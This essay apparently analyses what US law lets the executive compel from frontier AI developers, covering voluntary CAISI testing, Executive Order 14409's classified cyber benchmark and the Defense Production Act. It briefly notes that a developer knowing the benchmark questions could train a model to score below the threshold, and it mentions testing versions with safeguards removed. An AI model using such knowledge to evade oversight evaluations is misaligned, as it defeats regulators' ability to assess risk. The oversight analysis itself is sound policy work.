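# Voluntary Review and Compelled Submission of Frontier AI Models: What the US Executive Can Do Without New Legislation

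## What separates a request to review a model from an order to submit it?

US federal agencies test some frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, before their developers release them. The government's main worry is that such a model could help someone attack computer systems. This testing is voluntary review, which a developer may legally decline. Compelled submission would be a legally enforceable duty to give the government a model, or access to it, for examination. Congress has passed no statute that plainly creates such a duty. In June 2026, it became a practical question whether an older statute, written for another purpose, could create one.

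On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a framework for voluntary review and disclaimed any intention to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". (Preclearance means that nobody may release a model until the government approves it.) Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered one developer, Anthropic, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June (Cyber Security News, 2026).

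Commerce's action probably did not legally breach the 2 June order. The order's disclaimer applies only to its section on frontier models, while a later section preserves whatever authority a statute already gives an agency, and Commerce invoked export-control law. Nor could Anthropic have sued on the disclaimer, because under the usual closing clause the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. What the government may compel therefore depends on the statutes and on exactly what it is trying to compel.

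### Five demands

"Mandatory review" can mean at least five things, and an argument that works for one of them often fails for the next.

| Demand | What the developer must do | Legal authority the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Report facts | Describe its training runs, its plans or its security | A statute that lets an agency collect information from companies |
| Hand over test results | Supply the records of its own safety tests | The same power, for results that already exist; a further power to order tests the company has not run |
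| Give access for testing | Let government staff run and probe the model | A power to inspect or examine the product itself; a power to ask questions may fall short |
| Delay a release | Hold back a finished model | A power to license, or to forbid release for a time or until the developer meets a condition |
| Withdraw a model | Cut off people who already use it | A power to prohibit or recall, or to revoke or newly require a licence |

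President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked, stayed within the upper two rows of the table. It told the Commerce Department to require developers to report how they trained and protected large models, who held them, and how the models performed in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model do harm. The requirement did not oblige companies to wait for an answer before releasing a model. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while the order was in force, traces the requirement to the president's authority to gather information under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industry and national defence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise argues that even if this authority allows the government to demand reports on large training runs, the reports would not necessarily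 restrict release.

In practice, a demand of one kind can also impose another. Under the June framework, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model early, usually to find and repair software flaws. If Congress made that access compulsory and kept the 30 days, it would also impose a delay, and a court would look for legal authority for both the access and the delay. The order to Anthropic, by its terms, restricted one class of users, but the company could not comply without switching the models off for everyone, so the effect was a withdrawal.

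What each demand can achieve also depends on how the developer distributes the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that, with the model's architecture, let anyone with enough computing power run it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access, so customers receive only the output. A provider of remote access can withdraw a model within hours. Once a developer has published weights, people copy them, and an order to withdraw the model affects only the copies the developer still controls. For an open release, the demand that matters is therefore a demand to delay publication.

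Government staff can test a model and learn a good deal about it through remote access, without holding its weights, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A duty to "give access" might require the developer to provide an account on its own servers or to give the government a copy of the weights. A statute that authorizes requiring an account does not necessarily authorize requiring the weights. The June framework refers to access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but does not specify what form it should take.

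### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. Executive Order 14409 directs its commands to agency heads, who "shall" develop a classified benchmarking process and design a framework, while developers "would be able to" take part. A president needs little legal support to tell the National Security Agency to design a test, but he needs a source of power outside the order to place a duty on a private company. The leading case on where that power can come from is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

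In April 1952, with a national steel strike hours away during the Korean War, President Harry Truman issued an executive order directing his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The government did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure. Some statutes, including the DPA, had seizure provisions, but the government told the Supreme Court that the DPA procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It relied instead on the president's powers as chief executive and commander in chief. The Court ruled against it six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither.

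Truman's order formally instructed a cabinet secretary, but it was still invalid because the secretary had no authority of his own over the mills. Likewise, an order that tells an agency to "require" something of AI developers can bind them only if a statute gives the agency the power to impose that requirement.

Lawyers today mostly work from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to Congress. When the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, his authority is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own constitutional powers. This is a "zone of twilight", where events may count for more than legal theory. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".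 Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take over a plant, and Truman had followed none of their procedures. Courts still use the scheme, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* notes.

If a president, citing no statute, ordered all frontier developers to submit their models, and Congress had said nothing on the subject, the order would fall in the twilight zone at best. The government would rely on Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but thought that, where Congress has laid down no procedure, the president's independent power depends on how grave the situation is. That argument would be stronger for a model that could cripple the power grid next week than for a wage dispute. But in 1952 the Court refused to let the commander in chief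 take over private factories at home even during a war, and Justice William Douglas rejected the appeal to necessity, writing that "the emergency did not create power". A standing system for reviewing models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous looks much more like lawmaking than like a response to an attack.

This is why the serious proposals, and the order to Anthropic, start from a statute. If the statute covers the demand, the president is in Jackson's strongest category, and most of the dispute shifts from the Constitution to the meaning of words that Congress wrote before frontier models existed.

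### How courts read an old statute

Three bodies of law shape that dispute.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Before issuing a binding general rule, an agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. An agency therefore cannot usually extend an old statute to the AI industry just by announcing it. It has to build a record to support the rule, which takes months or years, and the models change in the meantime.

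The Act's exceptions may matter as much as its requirements. It exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from public comment and allows exceptions in emergencies, and Mark and Scher think it foreseeable that rules on AI would qualify. Congress can also exempt a whole programme from the Act, as it did for most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind modern export controls. A company challenging an export order therefore generally has to argue on other grounds, such as that the agency exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution.

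Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine required them to do so if the reading was permissible, even if the judges would have read the text differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still give an agency's view respect, and more of it if the agency adopted the view near the time of enactment, held it consistently and reasoned it well. An agency that first claims in 2026 that a statute from 1950 covers AI models can offer careful reasoning, but it can't show that it adopted this view near enactment or has held it consistently.

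*Loper Bright* still leaves some broad powers intact. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave an official discretion, the court decides how far that discretion extends and whether the official reasoned properly within it. The DPA's information-gathering provision, which lets the president obtain the information he deems necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, is written this way. The decision therefore weakens the government's position most where it needs an ambiguous word to mean something new, and much less where the statute plainly grants discretion.

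The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), after the Environmental Protection Agency read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act as permission to push electricity generation from coal to other sources. The Court held that the phrase was too general to give the agency power to restructure the energy market. An agency that claimed the power to license frontier models under a statute that never mentions them would invite the same objection.

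Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a system of government approval for AI models would trigger the major questions doctrine, citing private investment in AI of more than $100 billion in 2024 alone. That seems right for preclearance of a whole industry, but it is much less obvious for a questionnaire sent to half a dozen companies or an order about one model. The government might also argue that the doctrine doesn't apply to national security. The February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs weakened that argument but did not rule it out. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies and foreign affairs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), but only three of the justices relied on the doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*.

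People who have gone through the statutes largely agree that the executive cannot impose full licensing without Congress. Mark and Scher regard government approval of models as sound policy and still conclude that Congress must act before any agency can require it. The *Existing Authorities* memorandum deliberately includes powers that it considers unlikely to be used, and its short answer on a comprehensive regime is also "no". Neither work has an evident reason to understate the government's powers. According to the memorandum, however, several statutes could support parts of such a regime, and the main disagreement is over those parts.

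### Which agency does what

The agencies that know most about testing models are, for the most part, not the ones that can give orders to a developer.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Mark and Scher point out that NIST's founding statute gives it no authority to enforce those standards or to punish anyone who departs from them. CAISI therefore gets no regulatory power from NIST.

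The National Security Agency (NSA), on the military side of government, has the central technical role under Executive Order 14409. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The label alone does not oblige the developer to do anything. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps design the voluntary framework. CISA also issues binding directives, but those the order calls for concern the defence of the government's own civilian systems.

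The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sits in the Commerce Department alongside NIST, can compel companies in two ways. First, it administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules under ECRA that set out which goods, software and technology need a licence to go abroad or to reach a foreign person in the United States. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. Second, it runs the DPA surveys, in which companies must answer questions about their industry. The first power is meant for controlling exports and the second for national defence, so neither is well suited to a general check on whether a model is safe to release at home.

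The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. It can investigate an AI developer, but usually over something the company has already said or done, so it is poorly suited to examining a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

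## How does voluntary federal review of new models work?

A developer can send a new model to the government by two routes. Since 2024, CAISI has tested models under agreements with individual companies. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a programme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The government has published little about how the two routes relate to each other.

### The testing agreements

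CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to a framework for sharing its major new models with the institute before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

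The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 but kept the programme. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records. CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That count appears to include tests done after release, and NIST did not break it down by company or result.

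Meta had not signed an agreement when Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded from the May agreements that every major American frontier developer now participated. The White House was still publicly urging Meta to join on 24 June, according to Hale (2026), *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, and it is unclear whether Meta has done so since.

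An evaluation starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). This lets testers measure what the model could do if users later found a way around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

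The developer decides how to respond to the findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both improved the security of their systems after CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found problems, according to NIST (2025). Both companies wanted the help. If either had ignored the findings, CAISI could not have ordered a fix or held back a release.

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding, documents in which two parties set out what they intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. If OpenAI had withheld a model from the institute, the government could have complained or ended the arrangement but would have had no contract to enforce. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements does not specify their legal form, but it describes the product improvements they are meant to encourage as voluntary.

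NIST needs very little legal power to make agreements like these. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section to NIST's statute that directs the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy AI. The section also lets the director fund measurement research and enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements for that work. It doesn't give NIST the power to demand a model, so the agency can accept only what developers offer.

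CAISI's own position is weaker still, because Congress has not written the centre into law. Tom's Hardware reported that bills to do so had not passed by May 2026. A Commerce secretary can therefore rename or reorganise it without congressional approval.

### Protecting what the developer hands over

An unreleased model is a trade secret, and so are many of the details that testers may ask about. General laws protect such material once the government has it. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where a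 business customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A promise of confidentiality in a testing agreement therefore helps keep the developer's information exempt, even if the agreement is not otherwise enforceable.

A developer can get firmer protection from a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories use with companies. The statute governing these contracts forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets that its partner supplies. It also lets the parties keep certain results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. NIST's announcements do not indicate whether any of the five testing agreements is a contract of this type.

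The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become targets for hackers. Testing through remote access reduces the risk, but the government would still hold the results, including any description of how to misuse the model.

Confidentiality also limits what outsiders learn. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 it lost a director within days of hiring him. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting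 director since.

The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a presidential order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is probably why the name changed.

A more important change concerns who supervises CAISI's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials later told AP that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one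 of its offices. Some critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The move would not change developers' legal duties, because White House advisers, like CAISI, have no statutory power to demand a model.

### What Executive Order 14409 adds

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework around it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. NIST is only one of the bodies they consult, even though a NIST unit had run more than 40 evaluations.

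A benchmark is a set of tasks scored the same way for every model, so that testers can compare models. Here the agencies are to measure advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The text reserves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Literally, this phrase refers to setting the threshold. Under a later clause, developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets the threshold, but the clause doesn't name the official who answers them. The omission may make little difference in practice, since whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models are covered.

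The order gives no other definition of a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model qualifies, and has to ask. The category is also narrower than the word "frontier" suggests. CAISI evaluates models for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as cyber risks, but a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order even if CAISI found that it could help someone make a pathogen.

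For developers that take part, section 3(b) lays out a sequence:

1. While a model is still in development, the developer may ask the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

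The third step resembles Anthropic's earlier limited release of its model Mythos. In April 2026, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order adds a role for the government in choosing the organisations. It uses the word "collaborate", which does not give either side a veto. A developer that disagreed with the government's list could leave the programme and choose its own partners.

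The order's protections for access in the second step include requirements on "use" and nondisclosure. A limit on use could matter a great deal to a developer, because test results that show a dangerous capability could support an order against the model under another law. Section 3 leaves the wording of any such limit to the framework.

### When the 30 days run

The official text, which the White House published in the Federal Register, says developers may give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release, which comes later. CBS News and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* both put it roughly that way.

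Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 30 days before the first of those releases. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on 1 April. By then the banks and software companies would have had the model for a month, and the government would have had little chance to help choose which organisations received it.

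The correct reading also changes how much delay the programme could cause. Thirty days is the most that the government's period of access can add before the partners receive the model. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public may wait much longer than a month. For the government's own access, "up to" sets a maximum without a minimum, and a developer that offered a week would still be within the text. (The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).)

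The text also does not explain what happens when a developer plans no partner stage. The sensible approach would be to count back from public release, since that is when anyone outside the company and the government would first receive the model. The framework may settle this.

When the period ends, the developer can release the model without government approval and without waiting for a result. Section 3(a) has agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the agencies free to share nothing.

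### What section 3(c) denies, and what it leaves alone

Under section 3(c) of the order, section 3 is not to be read as providing for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. If an NSA official cited section 3 to forbid a developer from releasing a model until the benchmark was complete, the developer could point to 3(c) and refuse to wait.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises licensing, but the clause does not forbid licensing either. Its list also omits duties to report on a model and orders to withdraw one. Section 3 creates neither, but 3(c) would not stop an agency from imposing them under a separate statutory power. Section 5(a) makes this explicit by preserving the powers that statutes already give agencies.

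A company fighting a compulsory scheme could still cite 3(c) as evidence of the administration's policy. Doing so might embarrass the government, but a statement of policy does not cancel a power Congress has granted, and the president can amend his order at any time.

### What a developer loses by declining

The order does not penalize a developer for declining review or take away any of its legal rights, and the developer may still release its model on the day it chooses. But it gives up an early answer on whether the model is covered, any test results the government would have shared, and the government's help in choosing partners. Once the model is on sale, nothing in section 3 stops the NSA from testing it anyway and designating it a covered frontier model.

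Taking part also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to work more closely with defence and civilian agencies, but also to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The order does not guarantee that a reviewed model will be safe from later restrictions. Anthropic had been working with CAISI under an agreement for almost two years when Commerce acted against its models in June.

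The government has more to lose when a developer declines, because it could miss the most dangerous model of the year. The Congressional Research Service says the programme could also miss a risk if its criteria cover too few models or its review is too short to find the problem. A compulsory programme could have those two faults as well, but it wouldn't depend on the companies' consent.

### The unpublished framework

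On Monday 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). All three reportedly attended a closed meeting at the White House the day after the announcement. An official told Politico that the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

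Only one detail of the review's scope is public. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Politico that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost AI software, according to Semafor. If so, a lower-cost model could go unreviewed even if it was good at hacking, and so could any foreign model. This information is second-hand, though, and the final document may differ.

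The White House has no plans to publish the details. Semafor's columnist partly defended the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no real safety standard to hide. On this view, the programme is mainly useful for giving the government early notice of new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a much better reason to hide the test questions than the procedure. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, and without revealing any tests, officials could publish who receives a model, how they protect it and how a developer can dispute a finding.

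On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and to three White House officials about much of this. They posed nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. They asked what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too risky, which statutes it would use to restrict one, and which agency decides. They also asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

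The senators also asked what legal authority officials have to informally request changes to a model while an export control or other penalty is possible, and how officials record those requests. Secrecy weakens any voluntary programme because outsiders cannot tell whether a company accepted a suggestion on its merits or out of fear.

In their first question, the senators treat the framework as a possible basis for restricting a model's release or its customers' access. The text of section 3 provides for neither. But Commerce had just barred foreign nationals from using two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, so the senators had reason to ask whether review results could influence similar decisions. Answering that would require knowing the framework's rules on how agencies may use what they learn.

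In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). There is no sign that the administration had published it by early December.

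The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a separate, public document. It commits the signatories to police themselves, using outside auditors they hire and a board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for these steps. An audit under the Accord does not replace a government test under the June order.

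### Which models have gone through review?

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained in September. The public record therefore depends on what companies choose to mention.

The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. This is good evidence that OpenAI gave the government the model, since officials could easily contradict a false claim. Altman also spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes" in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, which sounds more like CAISI's testing than the NSA's, though he may have meant either or both. His reported remarks do not show how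 long the government had the model, whether the NSA designated it a covered frontier model, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

It is unclear whether the federal government reviewed Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A review would be unsurprising, since Google has had a testing agreement with CAISI since May and helped edit the draft framework. But the agreement does not guarantee that Google submits every model. There is also no duty to disclose a review, so silence from Google would not show that it had skipped one.

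## Can the Defense Production Act compel reports, tests or access to a model?

The government would probably look first to the Defense Production Act (DPA) if it wanted to require what developers now volunteer. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. The Act can probably compel reports, including the results of safety tests that a company has already run. It might also support a limited inspection of a model, though no court appears to have decided the point. It gives much weaker support for ordering a company to delay or withdraw a model.

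*The Defense Production Act of 1950* gave the president seven sets of powers over industry. Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Title I lets the president direct contracts and supplies. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and other incentives, so it cannot force a developer to do anything. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to gather information. The sections relevant to compelled submission are 101 in Title I and 705 and 708 in Title VII.

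### Section 705: reports, records and inspection

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, is broadly worded. The president may obtain information from any person, "require such reports and the keeping of such records", take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", as necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to administer or enforce the Act. The text reproduced by FindLaw also allows him to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS runs its industry surveys on that basis.

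A requirement to report facts is the easiest to justify. If BIS may ask a chip maker how many wafers it produces and for whom, it may ask an AI developer what it is training and how it guards the weights. Requiring the results of past safety tests is almost as easy to justify, since a developer that has run a test has a record of the result. The developer could not refuse because the results are secret, since the section has its own rule on confidential information, which would make little sense if companies could withhold such information.

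The case for compelling new tests is weaker. The government could argue that a report on a model's hacking ability is worthless unless somebody has measured it, and BIS surveys already make companies calculate figures they do not keep. But adding up figures from existing accounts is very different from designing an experiment that may take specialists weeks and whose result nobody yet knows. Section 705 covers obtaining information, keeping it and making inspections, and it does not mention creating new information. A company that had run no test could truthfully report that it did not know, which gives developers an incentive to test less so that they have less to disclose.

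The government could get around that by testing the model itself, but it would need access. Model weights are files on a company's servers, so it would be odd to deny that they are "property". It is less clear that testing them counts as "inspection". An official who opened the files would see only numbers and learn almost nothing about what the model can do. To learn anything useful, he would have to run the model, give it problems and perhaps connect it to hacking tools. The government would compare him to an inspector who switches on a machine to see how it works. The developer would reply that inspecting books, records and premises means looking at them as they are, whereas weeks of adversarial testing are research that uses the company's property.

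The government's reading seems reasonable for a short test on the company's own systems. It gets harder to defend as the testing grows longer, or if officials want a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and it is weakest if they want to take a copy of the weights. Title II of the original Act gave a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, so a court would hesitate to find the same power in the word "inspection".

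Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after an official has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If CAISI had tested a model by agreement, the developer could argue that the government already had adequate data. Voluntary review may therefore slightly weaken the case for a compulsory inquiry into the same model.

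According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes, a person who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, jailed for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the jail term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance under section 706.

Nothing in section 705 lets an official hold back a release while he waits for answers, or withdraw a model because he dislikes them.

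### The reporting rule of Executive Order 14110

The only attempt to apply the Act to frontier developers in general came in October 2023. Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports on training, security, possession of weights and red-teaming. The requirement applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) places the reporting requirement under Title VII.

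Commerce needed to identify which companies had to report even when no one yet knew what their models could do, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. It set a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens. (Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data.) Take a model with one trillion parameters:

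- Trained on 16 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is just under the line.
- Trained on 20 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The company must report.

The two models would probably be about equally capable, and a better design could make the smaller one more dangerous. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because even a modest model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips in one data centre if each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. Trump's June 2026 order avoids using size as a stand-in for capability by measuring cyber capability directly, though a developer could at least apply the computing threshold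 without help.

By January 2024, according to the White House, Commerce had begun using the Act to require developers to report. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule. It would have required a company to tell BIS every quarter whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions on the subjects covered by the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

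BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No court ruled on it. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705, so a later order could revive the reporting duty as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### Does "national defence" include the safety of a model?

The main objection to the 2023 rule was that the Act exists to get things made. Congress's opening findings are about the ability of American industry "to supply materials and services for the national defense". A report on whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen has little to do with supply. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans criticised Biden's use of the Act as "overreach". Broad use of the Act has drawn criticism outside AI too. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects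 to "an ever-expanding definition of national defense", although he is criticising subsidies for favoured industries. The Trump administration has not reversed that trend. In autumn 2026, with fuel above $4 a gallon, it announced it would spend $150 million under the Act to raise gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

The government's best reply is the text of the statute. Section 702 defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as military production. Its definition of critical infrastructure covers both computer and physical systems. Congress also wrote in the Act's statement of policy that officials should use the Act's powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks. A model that can break into a power grid's control software on its own falls fairly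 easily within that language.

Past surveys also support this use of the Act, because some went well beyond production capacity. In 2011 Commerce required telecommunications companies to list the foreign-made equipment in their networks and disclose security incidents, Bloomberg reported that year. That survey concerned whether an enemy could exploit a product already in use, which is similar to the question of how a developer protects its model weights. More conventional surveys continue. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back 3D printing in defence production. Newsroom America categorises the announcement under the Act.

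Biden's order also tried to link safety to supply by describing its aim as the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence. A military that buys AI does need to know whether the product works and whether a foreign government has stolen it.

All this supports requiring reports on cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons risks, and the security of weights. It would not support a questionnaire about bad medical advice or biased hiring tools. A court might also care that the 2024 proposal differed from most surveys, which study an industry for a time and then end. Quarterly reports triggered by each new model begin to look like ongoing regulation. Even so, section 705 leaves the president so much discretion that the government would have a better chance of defending the proposed rule than any of the uses of section 101 discussed below.

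### Section 101: buying access and directing supply

Section 101 gives the president two powers. The first lets him make a company perform defence contracts before its other work, and "require acceptance and performance" of such contracts by anyone he finds capable. The second lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions he judges necessary or appropriate for national defence.

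The government could use the priority power to get access to a model by making the developer sell it. This adds little for a model already on the market, since an agency can open an account like anyone else. Before release, the developer may have grounds to refuse, because Commerce's regulations, as Rozenshtein notes, let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. A developer that had shown its new model to nobody could say that it did not yet supply it. That argument would be much less convincing if 20 banks and software firms already had the model as trusted partners.

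The power to allocate comes closest to giving the president control over a model's release. Suppose the president ordered a developer to reserve a new model for the defence of the power grid for 60 days. The order would formally direct a scarce resource to a defence use, but it would also delay the release. Commerce's regulations provide for allocation orders that require a company to refrain from some action.

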